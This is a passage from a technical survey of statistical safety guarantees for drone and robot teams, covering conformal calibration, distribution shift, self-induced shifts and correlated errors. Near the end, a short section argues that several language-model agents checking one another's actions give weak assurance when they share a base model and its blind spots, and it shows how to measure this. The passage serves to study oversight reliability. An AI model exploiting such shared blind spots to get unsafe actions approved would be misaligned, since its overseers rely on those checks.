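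Phillips and colleagues calculate that the onboard computer could handle 3,968 drones. With the longest processing times from their second round of flights, the same formula gives about 630. In practice, the radio is the tighter limit, since each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. If losses are independent, at least one of five messages gets through 99% of the time. But losses caused by interference or distance often come in a row, which would make this figure too high.

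The method uses a simple motion model and doesn't depend on the controller's internals, so it can also work with a learned controller as long as the drone's real movement stays within the box.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Equations needed | What the result says | Largest team shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and colleagues | linear dynamics, controllers | certain, for a few steps | 9 vehicles |
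| *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* | dynamics, controllers | certain, for a limited time | 50 vehicles, 1 neural controller |
| Dong and colleagues | linear dynamics, controllers | certain, for unlimited time if the check succeeds | 10 agents, not proved safe |
| Lin and Bansal | dynamics | share of unsafe starts, with stated confidence | 3 cars |
| Smith and colleagues | dynamics or a simulator | share of failures among sampled starts | 2 drones |
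| Muthali and colleagues | other cars' dynamics | long-run share of misses | 1 car and its 3 nearest neighbours |
| Phillips and colleagues | simple motion model | warning, if the model holds and messages arrive | 8 real drones |

The results that hold with certainty all rely on known equations, so engineers who apply these methods to a surrogate must still add the calibrated error bound. Gates and colleagues' method suits a surrogate in which each agent reacts to a few fixed neighbours. The ten drones' neighbours change during flight, so the program would have to cover every possible set of neighbours or let each drone depend on all nine others.

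*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) trains controllers together with certificates, functions that rule out collisions if they satisfy certain inequalities. To handle changing neighbours, each certificate depends on one agent's current neighbourhood, so engineers check the inequalities for neighbourhoods instead of computing a reachable set for the whole team. In one comparison, robots stayed at least 0.27 from obstacles with certificates that represent the neighbourhood as a graph, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 with two simpler network types.

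For the ten drones, the most promising option seems to be to compute a joint flowpipe for the surrogate, including the relative positions of all 45 pairs, if the surrogate is small enough for star sets or zonotopes. None of the studies above demonstrates this for ten drones. The line of nine vehicles is the largest team that has a neural controller on every agent and a computed worst-case flowpipe, and that flowpipe covers half a second.

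## When deployment differs from the data

A calibrated bound holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Outside conditions can change that distribution, such as real air moving differently from simulated air, more gusts in winter, or a new motor from a supplier. Using the bound can also change the distribution. If a drone keeps an extra half metre from its neighbours because of a calibrated error bound, the neighbours fly differently too, and the errors engineers measured earlier no longer describe them. Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift.

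Engineers handle shifts from outside causes, such as weather, by making the bound strong enough to hold under a shift of limited size. If a change to their own safety margin causes the shift, they can also deploy the new margin, measure the errors again and adjust it.

### The distance between two distributions

Robust conformal inference keeps the old calibration runs but raises the threshold, so that it holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of theirs. The distance is usually an f-divergence. If P is the distribution of the calibration runs and Q that of the runs in deployment, it is

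D_f(Q‖P) = ∫ f(dQ/dP) dP.

The ratio dQ/dP is how many times more likely a run is in deployment than in calibration. The function f is convex, and f(1) = 0, so identical distributions have distance zero. All distributions Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ τ form a ball of radius τ around P.

Choosing f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. In the earlier example, strong gusts hit one run in 200, and one in 20 in a stormier season. If nothing else changes, the total variation distance between the seasons is 5% − 0.5% = 4.5%, so the probability of an unsafe run can rise by at most 4.5 percentage points. It rises by about 2.2 percentage points, from 0.35% to 2.6%.

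The score of a run depends only on the run, so the distribution of scores shifts by at most as much as the distribution of runs, and can shift much less. Suppose simulated positions have random noise of 1 cm, and real drones always fly 1 mm further left. The total variation distance between simulated and real flights is 4% for one position and 28% for 50 positions with independent noise, but a score of half a metre barely changes. Engineers therefore prefer to measure the shift in the scores.

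### Raising the threshold

For total variation, the correction follows in three steps:

1. Choose q so that a run from P has a score of at most q with probability at least 1 − ε + τ.
2. Under Q, the probability of the same event is lower by at most τ.
3. A run in deployment therefore has a score of at most q with probability at least 1 − ε.

Engineers use the (1 − ε + τ)-quantile of the calibration scores instead of the (1 − ε)-quantile, with a small correction for the number of runs. The threshold is finite only if

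n ≥ (1 − ε + τ)/(ε − τ).

For the claim that at most 1% of runs exceed the threshold, this means:

| Shift τ | Quantile | Runs for the marginal guarantee | Runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 199 | 598 |
| 0.9% | 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1% or more | none | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Once τ reaches ε, more calibration data can't help. A shift of 1% could turn one run in 100 into a kind of failure that never occurs in calibration, so the calibration runs can't bound the error in such a failure. The change from one gust in 200 runs to one in 20 is more than four times too large for a 1% claim.

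Other distances fail less abruptly. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, where f(z) = z ln z, gives a finite threshold for any finite τ, but it can require many calibration runs. The divergence between the two seasons is 0.071, and a 1% claim that allows for this much needs about 333,000 runs. The divergence is also infinite if real drones can do something that the simulator never produces.

Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a distance that allows every score to move by up to s and a share τ of the scores to change arbitrarily. The threshold is then the (1 − ε + τ)-quantile plus s. A constant offset of 1 mm adds only about 1 mm to the threshold, instead of using up several per cent of probability. This distance seems a better description of a simulator that is slightly wrong in every run, and *When Environments Shift*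 (2026) presents it alongside f-divergences as an option for safe planning. But engineers have to choose both s and τ, and Aolaritei and colleagues admit that in one of their tests it was not obvious how large to make them without empirical tuning.

### A noisier quadcopter and an unstable oscillator

In their 2024 work, Hashemi and colleagues calibrated on one system and then tested on a noisier version of it. They allowed for a shift τ in total variation and checked afterwards that the estimated shift was below it:

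| | Quadcopter, some extra noise | Quadcopter, more noise | Oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise compared with calibration | 1.34 times | 1.48 times | 1.38 times |
| Shift allowed for | 15% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Estimated shift | 14.5% | 24.0% | 20.9% |
| Coverage requested | 80% | 70% | 77% |
| Errors within the corrected bound | 88.6% | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Errors within the uncorrected bound | 70.9% | 49.6% | 55.7% |
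| Runs inside the corrected set | 100% | 100% | 95.91% |
| Runs inside the uncorrected set | 100% | 100% | 56.52% |

The correction mattered most for the oscillator, whose runs spread apart even from nearly identical starts. To get 77% coverage after the shift, the team set the threshold at the 99.5% quantile of the calibration scores. Coverage then fell by only 3.6 points, because most of the errors that grew were still below this threshold. At the uncorrected 77% threshold, coverage fell by about 21 points, nearly the full size of the shift. The correction has to assume a drop of the full size at every threshold, so here it delivered far more coverage than requested.

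The quadcopter's error bound required the correction, but the sets were so loose that the correction made no visible difference to the final result.

The coverage requested in these tests was never more than 80%, whereas the same team requested 99.99% for the quadcopter without a shift. With shifts of 15% to 25%, total variation can't guarantee coverage close to 99.99%. The "real" system in each test was also a simulation, with the noise increased until the estimated shift was just under the limit. The results confirm that the formula works when its assumption holds, but the tests didn't measure how much a real quadcopter differs from its simulator.

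### Where does τ come from?

Hashemi and colleagues estimated each shift by comparing 300,000 runs of the original system with 300,000 runs of the noisier one. Engineers with that many runs of the deployed system don't need the correction, because they can calibrate on those runs directly. For the oscillator, 12 runs would be enough, because the largest of 12 scores from the noisier system covers at least 77% of its new runs with 95% confidence, whatever τ is.

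Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, applied the same correction to simulated swarms of five, seven and ten drones. Their program uses the first 50 time steps of a flight among obstacles to predict the rest, up to step 120, and computes a lower bound on how well the flight will meet its requirements. They calibrated it on drones with a reference speed of 6 and tested it at 5.9. With five drones, the uncorrected bound fell short of the requested 80% coverage.

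This change in speed of less than 2% shifted the scores by an estimated 14.0%, 7.7% and 14.5% for the three team sizes. Even the smallest shift rules out a 1% claim. The estimates came from smoothed histograms of several hundred scores and have no confidence interval, so the true shifts could well be larger.

The best defence of the method is that nobody has to know τ. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a robustness parameter, much as control engineers design for a chosen amount of model error. Engineers can also calculate how large a shift would leave their claim true. Suppose the ten drones' flowpipe stays clear of the unsafe set for all errors up to some q, and none of 10,000 simulated calibration runs exceeds q. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of simulated runs would exceed it, and the 1% claim holds under any shift of up to 0.97%. If only the gusts change, the claim still holds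 when they hit up to 1.47% of runs instead of 0.5%, and engineers can compare that figure with weather records.

This is a useful way to report a result, but it can't make the tolerance large. A claim of 1% can't be guaranteed under a total variation shift of more than 1%.

Weather records help even more if only the weather changes. Lindemann and colleagues describe weighted conformal prediction, which corrects for a known change in the inputs much as importance sampling does. If gusts become ten times as common, each gusty calibration run gets a weight of 10 and each calm one about 0.95, and engineers take the quantile of the weighted scores. They then don't have to prepare for the worst shift in a ball. But 1,000 calibration runs include only about five gusty ones, which get 5% of the total weight, so a 99% threshold depends heavily on those five. The weights also can't correct for wrong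 physics in the simulator.

Real flights are still a better way to deal with a simulator's errors than the correction. Engineers need the correction mainly before the first flight, or for conditions they expect but can't yet sample.

### A safety margin that makes itself obsolete

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes distribution shifts that a system causes itself as a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot needs calibration data to choose its safety margin, but the margin affects how the robot moves and pedestrians respond to that movement, so the data depend on the margin no matter which dataset is used first.

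Binny and Dixit's solution is to go round the loop repeatedly. In their method, each car predicts where the others will be over the next ten time steps and plans a path that stays a minimum distance from the predicted positions. There is one margin for each of the ten prediction steps. A round works as follows:

1. Deploy the cars with the current margins, which are zero in the first round, and record a fresh set of runs.
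2. For each prediction step, take the largest prediction error in every run and compute the conformal threshold q̂.
3. Replace the old margin q with (1 − γ)q + γq̂, where γ is between 0 and 1.
4. Stop if the margins have barely changed. Otherwise, start again.

With a small γ, each round changes the margins only slightly. Binny and Dixit used 0.8 or 0.9 in their main tests, so the new data counted for most of each update.

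### Why the rounds should settle

The convergence proof measures the difference between two distributions of runs with the Wasserstein distance W, the minimum average distance runs must move to turn one distribution into the other. It assumes that changing the distribution from P to Q changes the conformal threshold by at most L₁·W(P, Q), and that changing the margin from q to q′ changes the distribution of runs by at most L₂·|q − q′|.

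Let T(P) be the distribution that results from calibrating on P and deploying the new margin. Combining the two assumptions gives

W(T(P), T(Q)) ≤ L₁L₂·W(P, Q).

If L = L₁L₂ is below 1, T is a contraction, so each round brings any two distributions closer together. The change from one round to the next is therefore at most L times the previous change. With L = 0.5, a first change of 60 cm is followed by changes of at most 30 cm, 15 cm and 7.5 cm. The distributions approach a limit P* with T(P*) = P*. There can't be two such limits, because T would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. At P*, deploying the margin no longer changes the distribution of the data used to compute it, so the conformal guarantee applies again.

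### Two cars, then three

Binny and Dixit simulated cars that start on a circle and cross to the other side. They compared using no margin, calibrating the margins once with 1,000 runs, and calibrating them in four rounds of 250 runs each. In a fourth variant, they also retrained the predictor in every round.

| | Collisions, two cars | Success, two cars | Collisions, three cars | Success, three cars |
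|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | 57.0% | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.0% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with retraining | 1.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

A run counts as a success if the car reaches its goal within 30 seconds without any collisions. With three cars, the success rate rose from 88.5% to 97.0%, an increase of 8.5 percentage points. The reported improvement of up to 9.6% is this same increase in relative terms.

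With two cars, calibrating once produced margins that were too wide. They failed to contain the other car's position in only 0.3% of predictions, although the target allowed 15%, and some runs ended in deadlock. Repeating the calibration helped more cars reach their goals but didn't reduce collisions. With three cars, all of which used margins, the same method produced margins that were far too narrow and failed in 40.4% of predictions, against a target of 10%. So engineers can't assume that a shift caused by the system itself will make the margins too wide rather than too narrow.

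Repeated calibration reduced the misses for three cars to 11.0%, close to the target, but the success rate rose only when the predictor was also retrained. The evidence for retraining is fairly strong because the 8.5-point gain in success rate is more than three times its standard error, if the three-car experiment used 200 test runs as the two-car experiment did.

### Can the constants be known?

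Binny and Dixit argue that L₁ is at most 1 under mild assumptions, citing Aolaritei and colleagues. That bound holds if the stated distance limits how far every run moves, but their proof limits only the average. Suppose the target is 10%, and 9.99% of runs have an error of 1 m while the rest have an error of 5 cm, so the threshold is 5 cm. If another 0.02% of runs change from 5 cm to 1 m, the average error grows by 0.19 mm but the threshold rises by 95 cm, so L₁ would have to be at least 5,000.

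The assumption about L₂ is also doubtful for collision avoidance. It requires paths to change gradually with the margin, and Binny and Dixit exclude abrupt switching when they justify the assumption. But a car that needs slightly more room may switch to passing on the other side, which moves its whole path by metres.

Engineers could estimate L by deploying two different margins and comparing the resulting thresholds. This gives the response between those two margins but doesn't establish an upper limit for all margins.

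The three-car tests suggest that the condition can fail. When Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point without retraining the predictor, the margins started to change again, and they concluded that the fixed point was unstable. A small change between two rounds therefore does not prove convergence. The proof also assumes that the thresholds are exact, but with only 250 runs per round, they vary by chance.

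Smoothing helps in some unstable cases. If raising the margin by 10 cm lowers the next threshold by 12 cm, unsmoothed updates swing further from the fixed point each time. With γ = 0.5, a deviation of 10 cm becomes 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1 cm, so the margins settle quickly. With γ = 0.9, it becomes −9.8 cm, so they settle very slowly. But if raising the margin by 10 cm raises the next threshold by 12 cm, smoothing doesn't help, because the deviation grows with each update for any positive γ.

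*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves a more general limit for predictors that change their own data. It defines L as the largest total variation shift in the data distribution per unit of change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both valid and informative predictions at the fixed point in every such environment. If L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires four times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much. A particular team with a large L may still be manageable, but engineers would need to know more about it than L.

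### The rounds before convergence

The convergence proof does not guarantee safety before the system reaches the fixed point. With three cars and retraining, errors exceeded the margins in 71% of predictions in the first round, 27% in the second, 12% in the third and 7% in the fourth, against a target of 10%. For predictions ten steps ahead, the first-round rate was 94%. Margins that fail this often in early rounds are acceptable in a simulator, but not on a road with real pedestrians.

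In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) raise the same objection and add a further margin for the shift that each update causes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* also aims for a guarantee in every round.

The idea works like this. Suppose that changing the margin from q to q′ never raises the score of any run by more than L·|q′ − q|, with the same starting state and noise. A new margin is then large enough for the shift it causes if

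q′ ≥ q̂ + L·|q′ − q|.

If the old margin is 0.3 m, the measured threshold is 0.5 m and L is 0.5, the smallest solution is q′ = 0.7 m. The 0.2 m above the measured threshold covers the effect of changing the margin by 0.4 m. For L = 0.9, the new margin must be 2.3 m, and for L = 1 or more there is no solution. Safety in every round therefore requires an upper limit on L that holds for each run, which is harder to establish than an average response.

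### All ten prediction steps together

Even at the fixed point, Binny and Dixit's guarantee applies to each of the ten prediction steps separately. With a target of 10% per step, the union bound allows 10 × 10% = 100% of runs to exceed at least one margin, so there is no guarantee for all ten steps together. The true share of such runs is probably much lower, because large errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur in the same runs.

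Reducing the target to 1% per step would limit the total to 10%, but at the study's 99% confidence this would take 459 runs per round instead of 250. Giving each run a single score, its largest weighted error, avoids the problem, and Binny and Dixit say their method is compatible with such scores.

### Freezing the margin

Engineers can avoid most of these difficulties by treating the repeated rounds as a search for good margins rather than as a proof. After finding them, they freeze the software, let all the agents react, and apply the zero-failure test to fresh runs. The result holds for any value of L, even if the rounds did not converge. Mahrous and Di Pietro likewise draw their final calibration data only after freezing the predictor.

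The test covers the other agents' reactions to the final margin because those reactions occur in the test runs. It doesn't cover agents that keep learning. For example, human drivers may discover over several months that cautious robot cars always give way, and start cutting in front of them. The engineers would then need new runs, even though their own software hasn't changed.

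## Statistical dependence between agents

Flying ten drones together 100 times provides 100 independent samples, and treating the 1,000 individual flights as independent can make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Suppose a strong gust hits 2% of runs and pushes all ten drones off course, and nothing else ever does. Engineers want to show that a drone goes off course in fewer than 1% of its flights, with at most a 5% chance of certifying wrongly. This takes 299 clean flights if flights are independent, so they fly 30 runs and count each drone's flight as a separate sample, for 300 in total. If the flights were independent, the drones would pass with probability 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.2%. But the drones pass whenever none of the 30 runs has a gust, which happens with probability 0.98³⁰, or 55%.

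Most dependence is weaker than this. Let ρ be the correlation between two drones in the same run going off course. For estimating the average share of drones off course, n runs of N drones are worth about

nN / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent flights. For 100 runs of ten drones, that is 1,000 flights if ρ = 0, 526 if ρ = 0.1 and 182 if ρ = 0.5. But engineers rarely know ρ, and the data may not reveal it. Thirty clean runs contain no trace of the gust that would have hit all ten drones at once.

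Treating drones in the same run as independent also makes conformal thresholds too low. Suppose 100 runs of ten drones give 1,000 scores, and ε = 1%. The usual formula sets the threshold at the 991st smallest score, which would be correct if a new drone added only one score to the pool, but its run adds ten related scores. Since whole runs are exchangeable, a drone picked at random from a new run is equally likely to have any of the 1,010 scores. The correct rank is therefore 1,010 × 0.99, rounded up to 1,000, which makes the threshold the largest of the original scores. A finite threshold at this ε still requires at least 99 runs, however many drones fly in each.

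### Each drone, each pair or the whole team

Engineers also have to choose which errors must stay within their bounds together. For the ten drones and a marginal guarantee, the main options are:

| What stays within its bounds | Calibration runs | Guarantee for all ten drones | Guarantee for one particular drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone, in 99% of runs | 99 | 90% | 99% |
| Each drone, in 99.9% of runs | 999 | 99% | 99.9% |
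| Each of the 45 pairs, in 99.978% of runs | 4,499 | 99% | 99.8% |
| The whole team, in 99% of runs | 99 | 99% | 99% |
| At least nine of ten drones, in 99% of runs | 99 | none | none |

When the bounds are set for pairs of drones, they apply to errors in relative position, and a drone counts as within bounds if all nine of its pairs are. A union bound over the 45 pairs allows each pair a failure probability of 1%/45, or one in 4,500, which requires at least 4,499 runs. For 95% confidence, engineers would also have to divide α among the pairs and would need about 30,600 runs. With one score for the whole run, they need 99 runs, or 299 for 95% confidence.

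The union bound is almost exact if large errors in different pairs are independent. But if one gust causes all of them, the union bound sets every threshold for a one-in-4,500 event when one in 100 would be enough.

A 99% guarantee that all ten drones stay within their bounds for a whole run also applies to each drone, because a drone is within its bounds whenever the whole team is. But engineers can't divide the remaining 1% by ten and claim 99.9% for each drone, because one drone with a worn motor could account for all the failures.

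Requiring only nine of the ten drones to stay within their bounds gives a much weaker guarantee than it seems to. Drone 7 could exceed its bound in every run without breaking the guarantee. For a single drone, engineers can claim only that one picked at random stays within its bounds with probability at least 0.99 × 0.9, or 89.1%. The option is poorly suited to collision avoidance because nine accurate drones form only 36 of the 45 pairs, and the tenth could hit any of the other nine. It makes more sense for jobs in which another robot can fill in.

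### One score for each class of robot

Teams often mix robots with very different errors, such as drones and ground vehicles. Cherenson and Panagou give each class its own score and its own safety margin, and let engineers set how many robots in the class may exceed it. Their method updates the margins in four steps:

1. The robots complete n runs with the current margins, and each robot records its largest error in every run.
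2. In every run, the robots of each class sort their errors. If the class has m robots and ℓ of them may exceed the margin, the class score is the (m − ℓ)-th smallest error.
3. For each class, the robots take the k-th smallest of the n class scores as the threshold q. They choose k with the binomial formula for calibration-conditional guarantees.
4. They set new margins that are larger than the thresholds by enough to cover the shift that the new margins cause.

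Suppose five robots have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 3.0, and one of them may exceed the margin. The class score is 0.6, and any margin of at least 0.6 covers four robots. The size of the largest error doesn't matter, and a different robot may have it in the next run. The robots' errors can depend on one another in any way, because step 3 ranks only whole runs.

Step 4 extends the condition for safely updating a single margin to several classes. With r as the list of current margins, r′ as the new list and κ as the most that a class score can rise per unit of change in the margins, it requires

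r′ ≥ q + κ‖r′ − r‖ for every class,

where the left side is the new margin of that class. The distance ‖r′ − r‖ covers all classes together, because a wider margin for the ground vehicles can also change how the drones fly. If no robot's error rises by more than some amount, no class score does either, since raising every number in a sorted list by at most x raises its k-th smallest by at most x. Among the margins that meet the requirement, the robots choose small ones that don't differ much from the current ones.

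A large κ limits how much each update can lower a margin. Lowering one margin from r to r − x requires r − x ≥ q + κx, so x can be at most (r − q)/(1 + κ). For κ = 9.4, each update closes less than a tenth of the gap between the margin r and the threshold q, and more than a third of the gap remains after ten updates. If no permitted margins meet the requirement, the robots return to a conservative initial margin.

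The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α, the class score stays within the new margin in at least 1 − ε of new runs. It rests on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent draws from one distribution, and the margins don't influence which robots take part.
- κ holds for practically every run and for all margins that the robots may choose.
- The conservative initial margin is valid whenever the robots return to it.
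- The communication network stays connected while the robots compute the scores and thresholds.

To measure the errors, engineers also need the true values, such as the target's recorded position. The assumption about κ is the hardest to verify, because a sample of runs can show that a proposed κ is too small but can't prove that it is large enough.

### Finding a quantile by talking to neighbours

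The robots can do steps 2 and 3 without a central computer. Each robot holds some of the scores and keeps its own estimate of the quantile. In every round, it averages this estimate with those of its neighbours, then raises or lowers the estimate depending on how many of the robot's own scores lie below it. The size of each adjustment comes from the same quantile loss that Hashemi and colleagues use to train surrogates.

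The estimates approach the correct value but may still be too low after a limited number of rounds. The robots therefore pass the highest estimate through the network and count how many scores are at or below it. If fewer than k are, they raise the value to the next higher score and count again. The result is never below the true k-th smallest score, so stopping early can make the margins too wide but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

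Cherenson and Panagou tested this with 200 scores spread over 40 robots. A message took up to 20 rounds to cross the network when each robot had two neighbours, and only two rounds when each had 24. The computed value was high enough in every test, even after 25 rounds of averaging. The robots could instead have forwarded all 200 scores to each other within those 20 rounds and sorted them, which seems simpler for teams of this size.

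### Carrying, flying in formation and tracking

The method was tested in three simulated tasks:

| | Carrying a payload | Formation flight | Target tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in one run | 3 light and 3 heavy drones | 3 ground vehicles and 3 drones | 5 ground vehicles and 5 drones |
| Robots in total | 6 | 24 | 40 |
| Permitted violations per run | none | 1 ground vehicle | 1 ground vehicle and 1 drone |
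| Calibration runs per update | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Updates | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Coverage requested for each class | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Confidence requested | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage measured | 99.9% light, 96.1% heavy | above 90% for both | above 90% for both |

In the payload task, an error is the difference between the lifting force a drone commands and the force it produces. Drones with a wider margin take on less of the load. When these margins replaced margins of zero, the drones' largest height error fell from 10.5 to 7.7 cm on average, while their typical height error rose slightly, from 5.3 to 5.6 cm.

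In the formation task, the robots stay clear of obstacles by using the margin, which covers errors in a learned model of each robot's acceleration. Without the allowance for the shift, coverage fell below 90% and more robots hit obstacles after the first update. Coverage for the drones also fell below 90% when each robot calibrated its own margin and ignored changes in the others' margins, which is good evidence that the robots need to calibrate as a team. But the guarantee allows one ground vehicle per run to exceed its margin, and that vehicle may hit an obstacle.

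In the tracking task, each robot estimates a region that should contain a moving target, and its score is how far the target gets outside it. If the guarantee has 90% coverage and allows one of the five robots to exceed its margin, a robot picked at random is only guaranteed to stay within its margin in 72% of runs.

The guarantees for a mixed team are also weaker than the table suggests. If two classes are each guaranteed to stay within their margins in at least 90% of runs, the guarantee that both do so in the same run covers only 80% of runs. Each update also has its own chance of error, so the stated confidence doesn't apply to all ten updates together.

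Cherenson and Panagou derived κ only for the payload task, where the equations of motion give 0.11 for light drones and 0.32 for heavy ones. In the other tasks they chose values between 1.6 and 11.6, so the coverage there is an experimental result. The theorem applies to those tasks only if the chosen values are large enough.

The 300 runs in the formation and tracking tasks came from four separate groups of robots that completed 75 runs each. They count as 300 independent samples in the simulation because every run has its own disturbances. Outdoors, four groups flying at the same time in the same wind would provide only 75 independent samples.

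### Tasks that require more than avoiding collisions

A drone team that never takes off satisfies the 1 m rule. Engineers can exclude this case with a temporal logic specification that also states what the drones must achieve and by when.

Zhao and colleagues required one drone in their simulated swarms to avoid the ground and the obstacles, reach a goal area by step 120 and stay in contact with an observer on the ground. The observer can communicate only with drones below 50 m, so a higher drone needs a link to a low one, either directly or through a relay drone, with a total length of at most 30 m. Signal temporal logic can express the first two requirements. For the third, the team used an extension with spatial terms such as "somewhere within this distance".

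A union bound works well for conditions that every drone must meet, but contact with the observer requires only one low drone within reach, and it can be a different drone at every step. The robustness value handles both kinds of condition by taking the minimum over conditions that must all hold and the maximum over alternatives, which leaves one number per run. Engineers can calibrate this number with the usual rank argument, so the complexity of the task doesn't increase the minimum number of runs.

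Engineers can score the error in a run's robustness value, which is a single number, or take the largest weighted error over all conditions, drones and time steps. The first option gives tighter bounds, while the second shows which drone may fail and when. With ten drones, Zhao and colleagues needed about 0.09 seconds per run to check the single number and 0.19 seconds to check every condition. Their specification covers only one drone's task, though. To certify all ten, engineers would use the lowest robustness value among the drones, which is still one number per run.

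*Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems under Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic* (Vlahakis, Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2025) uses signal temporal logic specifications to plan a team's movements. Each of ten simulated agents must visit two regions within set times and avoid three obstacles. Eleven overlapping groups (ten pairs and one group of three) must also each meet at some point during 100 steps.

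The method splits each agent's movement into a planned path and a random error. The score of a run is the largest weighted error of any agent or group, and the planner looks for paths that would still satisfy the task with errors up to the calibrated threshold. The team's earlier method used union bounds and could not guarantee a success rate above 70%, even when given the exact distribution of the disturbances. The new method was calibrated on 100 runs for a 95% success rate, and 97 of 100 test runs succeeded. This result is consistent with the target, but the test runs alone show only that the success rate is at least 92.4%, with 95% confidence.

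The agents divide the planning among themselves to save computing time. An agent replans only if its tasks are closer to failing than those of the agents it works with. If the agent can't find a path that satisfies a group task, it may accept a small violation, so the 95% guarantee doesn't always cover the group tasks.

This method handles richer tasks than Cherenson and Panagou's but needs linear equations of motion. It also assumes that disturbances are independent between agents, which allows engineers to combine separate recordings of each agent into artificial runs. These runs could hide the danger in the gust example. If engineers record drone 1 on Monday and drone 2 on Tuesday, the artificial runs will rarely contain a gust that hits both. Recording all agents in the same runs avoids this problem, and the conformal step then works without the independence assumption because each run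 has only one score.

### When language-model agents make the same mistake

Teams of language-model agents have similar problems. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of 120 papers, show that correct probabilities for single steps don't determine the probability that a whole run succeeds. In their example, a run has two steps that each succeed with probability ½. If both succeed when the same coin lands heads, the run succeeds half the time. If one needs heads and the other tails, it never does. Multiplying the probabilities gives ¼ in both cases. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the correct formula is

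Pr[both succeed] = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If 50 steps each succeed with probability 99%, the probability that the whole run succeeds can be anywhere from 50% to 99%, depending on how the failures overlap. If the failures are independent, it is about 61%. With 100 steps or more, the lower limit is zero, so a 99% success rate per step doesn't guarantee any minimum success rate for the run. These figures assume that the agent can't repair a failed step, but some agents notice errors and try again.

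Lin and colleagues also measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For each of the two models they tested, errors tended to occur in the same runs, so multiplying the success probabilities of the steps underestimated the agents' reliability. In simpler chains of questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions.

Standard conformal methods don't directly cover steps that depend on everything the agent did before. Developers can instead give each complete run one score, as with the drones. This works if new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks.

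Dependence between agents also weakens the common safety measure of having several agents check the same action and proceeding only if they all agree. According to Lin and colleagues, agreement is limited evidence that an action is safe when the agents share a base model, training history or source of documents, because they may repeat the same error. Suppose three agents each approve 10% of unsafe actions. All three approve only 0.1% of unsafe actions if their errors are independent, but at least 5% if they share a blind spot that covers 5% of unsafe actions. Adding more agents with the same blind spot doesn't lower that minimum. Developers can measure the overlap by giving all the agents the same set of unsafe actions and counting how many the whole group approves. Each action counts as one sample, regardless of how many agents judge it.

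## Average safety and safety in the worst region

Suppose one run in 100 starts with the ten drones in two groups on opposite sides of a narrow gap. All of these runs are unsafe, and all others are safe. The failure probability is 1%, so the team meets a limit of 1% even though it fails every time it starts this way.

An opponent who can choose where the drones start can make every run unsafe. Ordinary changes in traffic can also make failures more common. For example, a company's delivery robots may use 100 street intersections equally often and always get in each other's way at one of them, so 1% of runs fail. If that intersection gets busier and accounts for a fifth of all runs, the failure probability rises to 20%.

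An average guarantee still says something about a region of starting conditions if enough runs start there. Let r be the share of runs that start in region S. Then

Pr[ unsafe, given a start in S ] = Pr[ unsafe and start in S ] / r ≤ ε/r.

If at most ε = 1% of all runs are unsafe, then at most 2% are unsafe in a region where half of all runs start, and at most 10% in a region where a tenth start. In a region where 1% start, every run may be unsafe. Similarly, if an opponent can make no starting condition more than five times as likely as it is under D, the failure probability is at most 5ε.

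### Which guarantees samples can give

| Guarantee | Claim about the ten drones | Possible from samples alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | At most 1% of all runs are unsafe | Yes |
| Regional | At most 1% of runs are unsafe in each region on a fixed list | Yes, with enough runs from every region |
| Per-state | At most 1% of runs are unsafe from every single starting state | No |
| Worst-case | No run within the stated limits is unsafe | No |

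A regional guarantee requires more runs because each region needs its own test. With 20 intersections and a total α of 5%, each test can have a 0.25% chance of being wrong. That takes 597 runs without a failure per intersection, or 11,940 in total. In a simulator, engineers can start as many runs as they like at a rare intersection, but outdoors they may have to wait for the right conditions.

Per-state guarantees fail for a more basic reason, a known theorem about prediction intervals described in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). If a method guarantees coverage at every point without assuming anything about the distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length whenever the distribution isn't discrete. Starting positions vary continuously, so even 10,000 runs without a failure can't rule out failure from a state nobody sampled.

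A calibration-conditional guarantee doesn't solve this problem, because it still averages over starting states. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) likewise treats the two aims separately.

Engineers can get a per-state guarantee if they know the probabilities in the dynamics. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, did this for networks that advise an aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. They divided the possible states into cells and used a verification program to find every piece of advice the network could give in each cell. They then calculated an upper bound P(c) on the probability of a near miss from any state in cell c:

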